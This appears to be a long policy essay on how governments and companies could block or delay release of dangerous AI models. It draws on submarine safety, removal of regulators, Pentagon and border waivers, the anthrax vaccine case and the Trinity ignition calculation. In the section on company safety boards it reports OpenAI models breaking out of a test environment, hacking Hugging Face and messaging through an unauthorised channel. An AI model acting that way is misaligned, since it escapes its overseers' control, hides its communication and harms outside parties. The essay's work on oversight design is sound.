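Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. Better boats explain some of the improvement. The Soviet navy, under the same Cold War pressure, lost at least three nuclear submarines at sea between 1970 and 1989, but those accidents began with fires or explosions, which SUBSAFE doesn't cover.

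A more direct test came in January 2005, when USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed south-east of Guam. The collision wrecked the submarine's bow and killed one sailor, but the pressure hull held, and the crew surfaced and returned to port.

The programme slipped in the 1980s. The Navy ordered a full evaluation in 1984 and made the safety office independent in 1985. Audits then found discrepancies, and after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, a senior review group found that past success had made people complacent. They had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. No submarine had sunk, so the Navy learned of the problem only because it had sent auditors. It now makes staff listen every year to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

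### USS Scorpion

Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. It had entered service before SUBSAFE began, so it needed extensive work to qualify for a certificate. According to histories based on Navy records, such as Stephen Johnson's *Silent Steel* (2006), that work kept boats in the yard for many months when commanders wanted them at sea following Soviet submarines. The Navy therefore gave Scorpion a shortened overhaul in 1967 and deferred the full safety work, including changes to its emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks. Scorpion returned to sea with a depth limit.

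The evidence doesn't establish that the deferral killed her crew. Searchers found the wreck that October, nearly two miles down, south-west of the Azores. A naval court of inquiry could not determine the cause with certainty. Investigators have proposed an accident with one of her own torpedoes, a battery explosion, and flooding. The Navy found no evidence of a Soviet attack. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. He was responsible for the programme's technical requirements, so he had a reason to prefer that conclusion, though it may well be correct. Nobody can say whether a fully working emergency system would have saved the boat.

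The deferral exposes a gap in the veto. SUBSAFE officials could withhold a certificate, but evidently they couldn't keep an uncertified boat in port. Five years after Thresher sank, the Navy was still sending Scorpion to sea uncertified. An AI reviewer would be in the same position if a ministry could run a model that had failed review under "restricted use". A restriction also guards only against the danger it was designed for. Limiting Scorpion's depth reduced the risk from weak pipes but not the risk from torpedoes.

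### Who can fire the reviewer

Congress used to give civilian regulators more job security than a naval officer has. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve fixed terms, and by statute a president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member and former chairman, received an email ending his position "effective immediately". Hanson said President Trump had acted without cause and "contrary to existing law" (Los Angeles Times, *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety*, 2025).

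Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* noted that no president had fired a commissioner since the commission's creation in 1975. Weeks earlier, Trump had ordered an overhaul of the commission, faulting it for failing to approve reactors. His energy emergency was also in force, though nobody has shown that it played a part in the dismissal. A White House spokeswoman said in NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". A president can reasonably want that from a cabinet, but a safety reviewer who must always agree with the other leaders can't refuse anything.

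A year later such dismissals became much harder to challenge. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that Congress may not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Trump had fired its two Democratic members in March 2025, telling one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, that her service was inconsistent with his priorities. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises it must answer to him, and he can ensure that only if he can remove them. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent.

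The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to reach the members of dozens of similar bodies (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Under the Court's test, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. Forbidding a company to release its model would almost certainly qualify. In a separate case the same day, the Court protected Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator could hardly claim.

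MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, expects only a minor increase in executive power. He may be right about routine regulation, since presidents could already choose the commission's chair. But the power to dismiss a reviewer matters most when a president badly wants a particular answer, as might happen in a war.

Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, concludes that the decision rules out an independent federal AI agency, until now one of the most popular proposals. Rasser wants fixed terms for his review agency, but they would not stop a president from dismissing its head. The FRONTIER Act gives the final say to the commerce secretary, who never had protection from dismissal. An unprotected reviewer can still refuse, as FDA staff did over vaccines in 2020, but whether they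 do depends heavily on who holds the job.

### What Congress could still do

Congress can make firing reviewers less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority vote. Suppose an AI commission had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to release a model without a full review. A president who fired the two members from the other party would leave only three, too few to approve such a release until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

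This works only if a missed deadline means no release and the law forbids temporary appointees. But then two stubborn members, or a Senate slow to fill vacancies, could block a useful defensive model.

Wilf-Townsend would instead move much of the testing to outside auditors, whom a president can't dismiss. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. But auditors may come to depend on the companies they audit. He cites a study in Gujarat, India, which found that auditors systematically underreported pollution when the factories chose and paid them. When researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell.

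Auditors can't take over the final decision either. The courts might not let Congress hand government power to private bodies, and Wilf-Townsend thinks national security reviews should stay with the government anyway. But an auditor could publish a finding that a president would have to contradict in public.

### Anthropic's blocking options

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published two days before the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against the company, proposed that a government agency be able to block unsafe models and offered several ways to limit that power. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated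 research that worsens the other three), publish the results, and engage an independent evaluator.

The agency could act on any of four violations:

- the developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator lacked enough time or access to do the job properly;
- the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on.

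It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Treating too little review time as a violation is valuable in an emergency because rushing the reviewer would no longer be a safe way to pass the gate. A developer that gave its evaluator one afternoon would have broken the rules even if the evaluator found nothing.

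To prevent overreach, policymakers could require the agency to ask a court for each remedy instead of imposing it directly. Where catastrophe is imminent, the court could fast-track the case, or the agency could immediately impose a provisional remedy that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Policymakers could also allow the agency to act only on the four violations, and not on its own view of the risk. These options could be combined.

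Bringing in a court partly addresses the problem raised by *Slaughter*, because federal judges have life tenure and a president who wants a model blocked would have to persuade one. But it offers no protection when the president wants the model released, because he could tell the agency not to sue or replace its head with someone who won't. Congress could fix this by also letting someone the president can't dismiss sue, perhaps a state attorney general.

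In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan contrasts Anthropic's proposed regime, in which the government could block or reverse a release, with OpenAI's blueprint, whose evaluator could do neither. The two do differ in this way, but Anthropic's version isn't quite a release gate. A developer would publish its test summary when it deploys a model and a broader risk report every six months, so the finding that triggers a ban could come after the release, and the ban would then stop the next model.

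### Safety boards inside companies

Company bodies can act before a release without waiting for Congress. Three of them are relevant to who would win in a crisis.

| Body | What it can do | Who could overrule or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halt a release | The nonprofit's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board |
| Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | Approve or refuse the release of the most capable models | Executives of the two companies |
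| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect a majority of the company's directors | A large enough majority of shareholders |

The evidence of real power is strongest for OpenAI's committee. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved", and the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured its power to halt releases when the company restructured in October 2025. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays twice, had caused others by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, acknowledges that this is encouraging, though OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee acted.

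A bigger problem is that the committee may know too little. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has dedicated staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May, and outsiders don't know whether anyone had told the committee.

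The committee's information comes largely from the company it oversees. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and the committee oversees those decisions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes. Outside evaluators might fill the gap. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised them "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive.

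In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The first review is an improvement because the Hugging Face attack came from models that no customer had used. But the reviews are company policy, and OpenAI's leaders could shorten them in a crisis unless the committee objected.

OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised concerns. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision meant losing ground to competitors, but it came the day before a White House meeting at which AI companies faced pressure to be more careful. It is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond if the government were demanding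 the model.

The committee has since gained some independence. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano worked on testing frontier models at the US government's AI centre. Like Kolter, he has no vote on the company's board, so the two have less reason than their colleagues to worry about the company's revenue.

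The Deployment Safety Board's veto failed under ordinary competition, without any emergency. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board didn't know about the tests until it heard reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, but later acknowledged that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

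Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, so they don't profit from an early release. But they choose directors and don't approve individual models. If the board released a dangerous model in a crisis, the trustees could replace directors afterwards, but they couldn't recall weights that had already been published.

A company that refuses also has to withstand pressure from the government. In late February 2026, just before the war with Iran began, Anthropic rejected contract terms that the Defense Department wanted. Wilf-Townsend recounts that Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label typically reserved for foreign entities, and announced that military contractors could do no business with it. A federal court blocked the measures. Anthropic held out through this first stage of the dispute, but a smaller company might have given in before a judge could act.

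### Who elected the reviewer?

Critics of such vetoes have a serious argument, which the U.S. Supreme Court majority stressed in *Slaughter*. Voters can punish a president for a bad decision, but not a commissioner with a seven-year term. The majority quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The problem is worse in war, when a reviewer might block a model that would have stopped an attack, perhaps without having seen the intelligence, and never answer for the deaths. A company committee has an even weaker claim to decide how a country defends itself, since no legislature chose its members or can remove them.

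One reply is that a statutory veto has a democratic source, since Congress votes to create it and can vote to change it, as it did when it exempted the Tellico Dam. Elected officials often bind themselves in advance because they know how they will feel in a crisis. Speed also doesn't always help the war effort, as the Navy learned when it lost its most advanced submarine in peacetime.

The veto can also be narrow. SUBSAFE officials decide whether a submarine is watertight and can surface, and leave its mission to the fleet. An AI reviewer could decide whether a model's safeguards work and whether it would help an attacker build a weapon, while ministers decided what to use the model for. This doesn't remove the objection, because refusing the only model that can do a job also blocks the job. But a narrow veto gives the reviewer much less room to substitute her politics for the government's.

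A country that still found this unacceptable could let the president overrule a refusal, provided he signed the decision himself, stated which finding he was rejecting, and sent the reviewer's reasons to Congress before the release. Voters would then know whom to blame, which is what Hamilton wanted, and a president might hesitate to put his name on a release that his own experts had refused. This seems a fair compromise for a hosted model. It is a poor one for published weights, because copies would stay in circulation even if voters removed the president.

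## Requirements no official may waive

A president who wants an AI model released can dismiss the reviewer who refuses, but the rule she was enforcing still applies. If that rule is a memo, he can have it withdrawn the same day, but he normally needs Congress to change a statute. American rules are ranked, and a higher rule overrides a lower one and is harder to change.

| Kind of rule | Who can change it | How long it usually takes |
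|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress, then three-quarters of the states | Years |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses without him | Months, or days in a crisis |
| Regulation | The agency, normally after it publishes a draft and considers comments | Months or years, less if it can show good cause |
| Directive, memo or executive order | The official who issued it, or a superior | A day |
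| Company policy | The company's leaders | A day |

An agency has to obey its own regulation until it repeals it. In October 1973, a Justice Department regulation protected Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, from dismissal for anything short of "extraordinary improprieties". On President Nixon's orders, the acting attorney general, Robert Bork, fired Cox and abolished the regulation three days later. A federal judge ruled the dismissal illegal because the regulation was still in force when Bork fired him, but Cox didn't get his job back. The case against Bork would have been much weaker if he had abolished the regulation first.

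A rule's legal rank matters less if its text lets an official waive it. A statute that ends with "unless the secretary decides otherwise" gives little more protection than a directive.

### Two Pentagon waivers

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement. The strategy lists testing and evaluation, certification, security authorisations and contracting rules among the "blockers". Under the strategy, a main criterion for buying AI is whether the military can use the vendor's newest models within 30 days of their public release.

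A board like this can do some good, since old directives pile up and nobody else may have the authority to clear them. But it puts testing in the same category as paperwork. Some military testing would survive because Congress requires it by law. For example, a major weapons programme can't go into full production until it has completed realistic operational tests. That statute doesn't cover a commercial model that the Pentagon buys as software.

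The strategy also requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Company policy ranks lowest, and under such a contract a developer could no longer enforce limits stricter than the law.

The Pentagon already had a release gate for one kind of AI. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research in the first review and the one for acquisition in the second. Before fielding, they verify that:

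- commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force;
- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves;
- lawyers have completed their review.

The Pentagon may not field the weapon unless the officials approve it. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. This is a good rule for AI models too. The directive exempts several groups of weapons, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. It also doesn't apply to cyber weapons, so a model that finds and attacks software flaws on its own would not need this review.

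Paragraph 4.2 lets any of the four officials who conduct the reviews ask the deputy secretary to waive them in "cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. The only real restraint is that the manager of a weapons programme must persuade one of the reviewers to request the waiver.

The waiver covers the senior review but not the directive's separate section on testing. Engineers would still have to test a rushed weapon, although no senior official would have to confirm that they had. The testing section isn't a statute either, so the Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive it. Together, the two waivers could remove both requirements without any change to the directive. Outsiders might not find out, because the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular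 weapon.

### What Congress has required so far

The yearly defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces the provision, which also covers "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't avoid the requirement by renumbering the document.

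The law doesn't limit the waivers, and a weapon could reach the battlefield within a month, before Congress hears of the waiver. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon would have to report a testing waiver from the Barrier Removal Board, since the board's power comes from a different memo. And if a new version of the directive dropped the senior review, officials could skip the review without a waiver, so the Pentagon would have nothing to report.

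On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing but also for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Nobody outside the government can enforce either instruction, because under section 7(c) the memorandum creates no right that a court would recognise.

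The update was due by 3 September. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) described it as still pending, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. This uncertainty about whether the rule has changed is a weakness of governing weapons by directive.

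People who know the directive disagree about how much a revision matters. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Hegseth in a letter that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) added that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing an incident to get an ally to expel American forces from its bases. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, is less worried. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, though he thinks Congress should legislate the human role in decisions to use force. The best argument for leaving such rules in directives came from Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, who said that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months.

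NSPM-11 also removes a safeguard that an AI gate might rely on. National security agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The military has a good reason for this, since a vendor in a dispute with the government could otherwise switch off a tool in the middle of a battle. But it also means that a developer that discovered a dangerous defect after an emergency release couldn't cut off access on its own. Someone inside the government who is independent of the commander using the model would need that power.

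Congress may put the weapons review itself into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would do so, set testing criteria and create a register of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares that bill with a version the full House had passed by mid-October.

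If the Senate text becomes law, the deputy secretary could no longer rewrite the review alone. Whether he could still waive it would depend on whether the drafters also carried over paragraph 4.2. The bill also categorically bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which is close to a true bar on waiver. Its testing duties look less secure because the Pentagon office that would check the results faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and a bar on waiver would not ensure thorough testing by an understaffed office.

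### A waiver clause for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies work under a better waiver clause. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025. The memo sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit. These practices include testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

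An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a specific application only after assessing that system's risks and finding in writing that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, reassess it every year and publish a summary. If the officer has granted no waivers, the agency must say so publicly.

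Officials seem to rarely use the waiver clause. The inventories of AI uses that agencies publish each year show few signs of waivers, and several agencies have posted notices that they have none. Publicity may be discouraging waivers, but agencies also have easier options. They can decide that a system isn't high-impact, or run it as a limited pilot, which is exempt from the minimum practices. Agencies didn't have to follow the practices until April 2026, so the record is short. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, and OMB could withdraw it at any time, as it replaced the Biden administration's version in 2025.

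### The anthrax vaccine

Congress had written a much stronger rule for experimental medicine. During the 1991 Gulf War, the FDA had let the Pentagon give troops unapproved drugs meant to protect them from chemical and biological weapons without their consent, and many veterans later blamed those drugs for lasting illness. Congress responded in 1997 and 1998 with section 1107 of the code of military law. It required the military to obtain service members' informed consent before giving them an investigational drug or one "unapproved for its applied use". Only the president could waive this requirement, for a particular military operation, and he had to determine in writing that getting consent was not feasible, against the member's best interests or not in the interests of national security.

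In March 1998 the Pentagon began compulsory vaccination against anthrax. The National Institutes of Health, which regulated vaccines at the time, had licensed this one in 1970, based mainly on a study of mill workers who handled animal hair and usually caught anthrax through the skin. The military feared a weapon that troops would inhale, but an FDA panel had said in 1985 that the evidence for protection against inhaled anthrax was thin, and the agency had never finished its own ruling on the question. Hundreds of service members refused the shots, and the military punished many of them, some by court-martial.

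Six anonymous service members and civilian contractors sued in March 2003, the month the invasion of Iraq began. On 22 December, in *Doe v. Rumsfeld*, Judge Emmet Sullivan found that the anthrax vaccine was unapproved for inhaled anthrax and ordered the Pentagon to stop compelling people to take it. He wrote that without consent or a presidential waiver, the government could not demand that troops "also serve as guinea pigs for experimental drugs".

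Eight days later, the FDA issued the ruling it had left unfinished for 18 years, declaring the vaccine effective regardless of how a person was exposed. The judge then lifted his order for everyone except the six plaintiffs. But in October 2004 he threw out the FDA's ruling because the public had never had a proper chance to comment on evidence the agency had relied on. This time he stopped the compulsory programme for all troops, while the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

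President Bush could have restarted the military's anthrax vaccinations by signing a determination, but he never did. The Pentagon instead used the new emergency use authorisation. In December 2004 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, determined that there was a significant potential for a military emergency involving anthrax, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 27 January 2005. The judge changed his order that April to allow vaccination under the authorisation.

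Troops offered the vaccine under the authorisation could still refuse it without punishment, and a companion statute again allowed only the president to take that choice away. About half refused. In December 2005 the FDA again ruled the vaccine effective, this time after proper public comment. In October 2006 the Pentagon announced that compulsory shots would resume for troops going to the Middle East and South Korea, and courts later upheld the FDA's decision.

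A statute had therefore stopped a compulsory military vaccination programme for about two years during a war, and officials complied. But the programme had run for more than five years before a judge first intervened, and by then the military had vaccinated about a million people. The halt also carried a risk, because the FDA eventually concluded that the vaccine worked. If an enemy had used anthrax in 2005, many of the troops who had refused the vaccine would have been less well protected.

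Only the president could waive section 1107, which made it strong, though not strictly unwaivable. An official who wanted to skip consent had to ask him to sign a statement that soldiers would receive an unapproved drug against their will. It isn't known why Bush didn't sign one, but few presidents would want to.

### One official who can waive every law

Congress took the opposite approach to fences on the Mexican border. Since 2005, section 102 of the REAL ID Act has let the secretary of homeland security waive "all legal requirements" that she decides, in her "sole discretion", would slow the building of border barriers and roads. She needs no declared emergency, evidence or consultation, and a waiver takes effect when she publishes it in the Federal Register. A 1996 version of the power covered only two environmental laws.

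Opponents can sue only if they claim that a waiver violates the Constitution, and they must do so within 60 days. They have no ordinary appeal and can only ask the Supreme Court to review the case, which it has repeatedly declined to do in these cases.

In October 2007, a federal judge halted construction of a border fence along the San Pedro River in Arizona after finding that the government had probably not studied the environmental effects properly. About two weeks later, Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff waived the law requiring that study and more than a dozen others, and the work resumed. The following April, he waived more than 30 laws for about 470 miles of the border. Secretaries under Presidents Trump and Biden have also used this power.

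Supporters can say that the waiver power does what Congress intended, since lawsuits had held up a stretch of fence near San Diego for years, and that voters can punish a president whose secretary abuses the power. But the laws Chertoff waived were all statutes, several with no emergency exception, and a newer statute of the same rank let one official set them aside. A release gate for AI would be just as vulnerable to a single sentence in a later defence law that allowed a secretary to waive all legal requirements for urgent AI deployments.

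### Sonar off California

A court can also decline to enforce a requirement that is still law. In 2007 the Navy was planning training exercises off southern California with a type of sonar that can injure whales. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a full study before the government does anything likely to harm the environment significantly, and the Navy had not finished one. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. A judge let the exercises go ahead under six restrictions, one of which required the Navy to shut off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

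In January 2008, President Bush exempted the exercise from the coastal law, and the White House's environmental council approved "alternative arrangements" in place of the study, which its regulations allowed in "emergency circumstances". The lower courts were not persuaded that a long-planned exercise was an emergency, and kept the restrictions.

In November 2008, in *Winter v. NRDC*, the Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions the Navy was still challenging. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that even if the Navy had broken the law, a court must weigh the public interest before ordering anyone to stop, and that an undertrained fleet was a more serious danger than harm to an unknown number of animals. He didn't decide whether the Navy had broken the law or whether there had been an emergency. He added that military interests "do not always trump other considerations", but he didn't think this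 case was close.

*Winter* makes *Doe* less reassuring. The anthrax plaintiffs had a stronger case than the NRDC, because their own bodies were at stake and section 1107 forbade the act itself, while the environmental law only requires a study first. But a judge hearing a similar case today would have to apply *Winter*, and defence officials would testify that the delay endangered troops. A release gate that requires only a report resembles the environmental law more than section 1107.

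### Writing a bar on waiver

A ban on waiving a requirement can hold only if it is stated explicitly, someone can sue to enforce it, a court can act in time, and no broader power overrides it.

The law should forbid release without a completed review and bar anyone, including the president, from waiving that requirement, whether or not there is an emergency. If the law doesn't mention waivers, officials will look for permission elsewhere. In view of *Winter*, the law should also require courts to stop any release that breaks the rule, without weighing the public interest again. In the Tellico case, the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam because it believed Congress had already done that weighing.

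Finding a plaintiff is harder for an AI gate than it was for the vaccine. Federal courts hear only people with a concrete injury of their own, and Congress can't remove that requirement by statute. A soldier ordered to take the vaccine plainly qualifies, but a citizen who fears what an unreviewed model might do probably doesn't, at least until something has gone wrong. A rival developer might, since courts have long let companies sue when an agency unlawfully lets a competitor into their market. A company that waited for its review would have both a financial injury and a reason to act quickly. Hospitals or power companies that could show a substantial and imminent risk from the model would also have a plausible claim. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause solves the problem only for developers who want to lift a restriction.

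The anthrax plaintiffs waited nine months for their first ruling, which would be far too late if a model's weights had already been published. As with an override, the law should require a day or two of public notice before any release without a completed review, so that a judge could issue a temporary order before the release.

Displacement is the hardest of these problems to prevent, because officials who lack one power often have another. A current example is Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command for military drones, which needs authorisation from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a memo in which the project's leaders wrote that if no legislation arrives, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That may be legal, and a determined department would approach a release gate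 the same way. Drafters can go through the existing emergency powers and state that none applies to the gate. They can add that a later law displaces the gate only by naming it. The Supreme Court has said that such a clause can't bind a future Congress, but it would at least make judges hesitate to read a vague phrase in a spending bill as a repeal.

All of this makes a rule rigid, so the rule should cover very little. A ban on publishing the weights of an unreviewed model is a reasonable candidate. Publication can't be undone, and few emergencies would require it because defenders can use a hosted model instead. A detailed list of tests is a poor candidate because it would go out of date as quickly as Senator Rounds fears, giving officials a good argument for breaking the law.

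### What a bar cannot prevent

Congress can repeal any bar it has written, as it showed with the Tellico rider. A president can also claim that the Constitution gives him a power no statute can remove. Congress had made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and a related law the "exclusive means" for wiretapping inside the country. In January 2006, the Justice Department defended President Bush's secret wiretapping programme by arguing that Congress had implicitly allowed it when it authorised war against al-Qaeda. The department added that if the surveillance law did forbid the programme, the law was unconstitutional to that extent. The Supreme Court never ruled on this.

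Presidents seldom win such arguments in court. In the steel mill case of 1952, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. In 2015 the Court sided for the first time with a president who had directly defied a statute on foreign affairs, and that case concerned the place of birth printed in passports. But a president doesn't need to win if the release is complete before a court rules. His claim would also be strongest when he is commanding his own forces in wartime, so a bar on waiver is more likely to bind a company that wants to publish a model than a general who wants to use one.

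Secrecy can defeat all four requirements at once, because nobody sues over a release they don't know about. In February 2013, about three months before Snowden's leaks began, the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to Section 702 surveillance. The plaintiffs, who included lawyers and journalists with clients and sources abroad, couldn't prove that the government was intercepting their calls.

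The 2025 law on weapons waivers deals with part of this problem. The secretary's notice must be unclassified, although he can put sensitive details in a classified annex. The committees don't have to publish the notice, but their members can say openly that a waiver exists. An AI law could go further and require publication of that one fact.

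## A safety calculation kept in wartime: atmospheric ignition before Trinity

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, held its first test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945. Beforehand, its physicists checked whether the explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. No law required them to, and no outsider could have sued to stop the project, because hardly anyone knew it existed. Some writers on AI cite the episode as proof that builders under pressure can stop to calculate, and others as proof that they will risk destroying the world. Much of what both groups repeat comes from a 1959 magazine article.

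### Teller's question

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, also releases energy. But nuclei repel each other electrically and fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which takes temperatures like those inside stars.

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theoretical physicists in Berkeley, California, to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If their fusion heated the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction might never stop.

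Serber (1992) recalls in *The Los Alamos Primer* that Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, "put in the numbers, and showed that it couldn't happen", and that atmospheric ignition was a question "only for a few hours". In Los Alamos National Laboratory's account, Bethe came back after an hour and said "rubbish".

Oppenheimer still thought the matter serious enough to raise with Arthur Compton, the Nobel laureate who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Oppenheimer took a train that summer to see Compton, who drove him to a holiday home in Michigan. Nautilus dates the visit to July 1943, but 1942 fits better with Serber's account, although Serber has Oppenheimer telling Compton by telephone. Serber complains that Compton talked about the possibility, that it got into a document sent to Washington, and that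 officials kept asking about it afterwards.

### Why the air does not keep burning

A match can light the corner of a damp log, but the fire dies if evaporating water removes heat faster than the flames supply it. Similarly, fusion could spread through the air only if each newly heated region gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy.

Most of the loss is radiation. In air this hot, electrons have come loose from their nuclei. Fusion throws out fast nuclear fragments, which pass some of their energy to the electrons. The electrons swerve as they fly past nuclei and give off X-rays, and the X-rays escape because the air is transparent to them. Physicists summarise the contest in a safety factor:

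S = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

The reaction can spread only if S is below 1.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure:

- They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they touched, which gave each pair a target area of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In one version they ignored even the electrical repulsion that keeps slower nuclei apart.
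- They credited every fusion with 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), although many would release less.
- They assumed at first that all this energy stayed where the fusion released it.

Even then, S stayed above 1 at every temperature. At the lower temperatures considered, radiation removed energy thousands of times faster than fusion supplied it. But S fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. At that temperature, fusion would add about 1.3 MeV per nitrogen nucleus every millionth of a second, and radiation would remove about 2.1 MeV.

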